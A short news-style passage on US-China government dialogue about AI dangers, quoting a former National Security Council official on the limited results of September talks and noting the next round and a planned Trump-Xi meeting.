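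A more modest aim is to get the two governments used to discussing the dangers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the best that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks could build some confidence between the two governments. The next round was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report that covered the preparations but not the meeting itself. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
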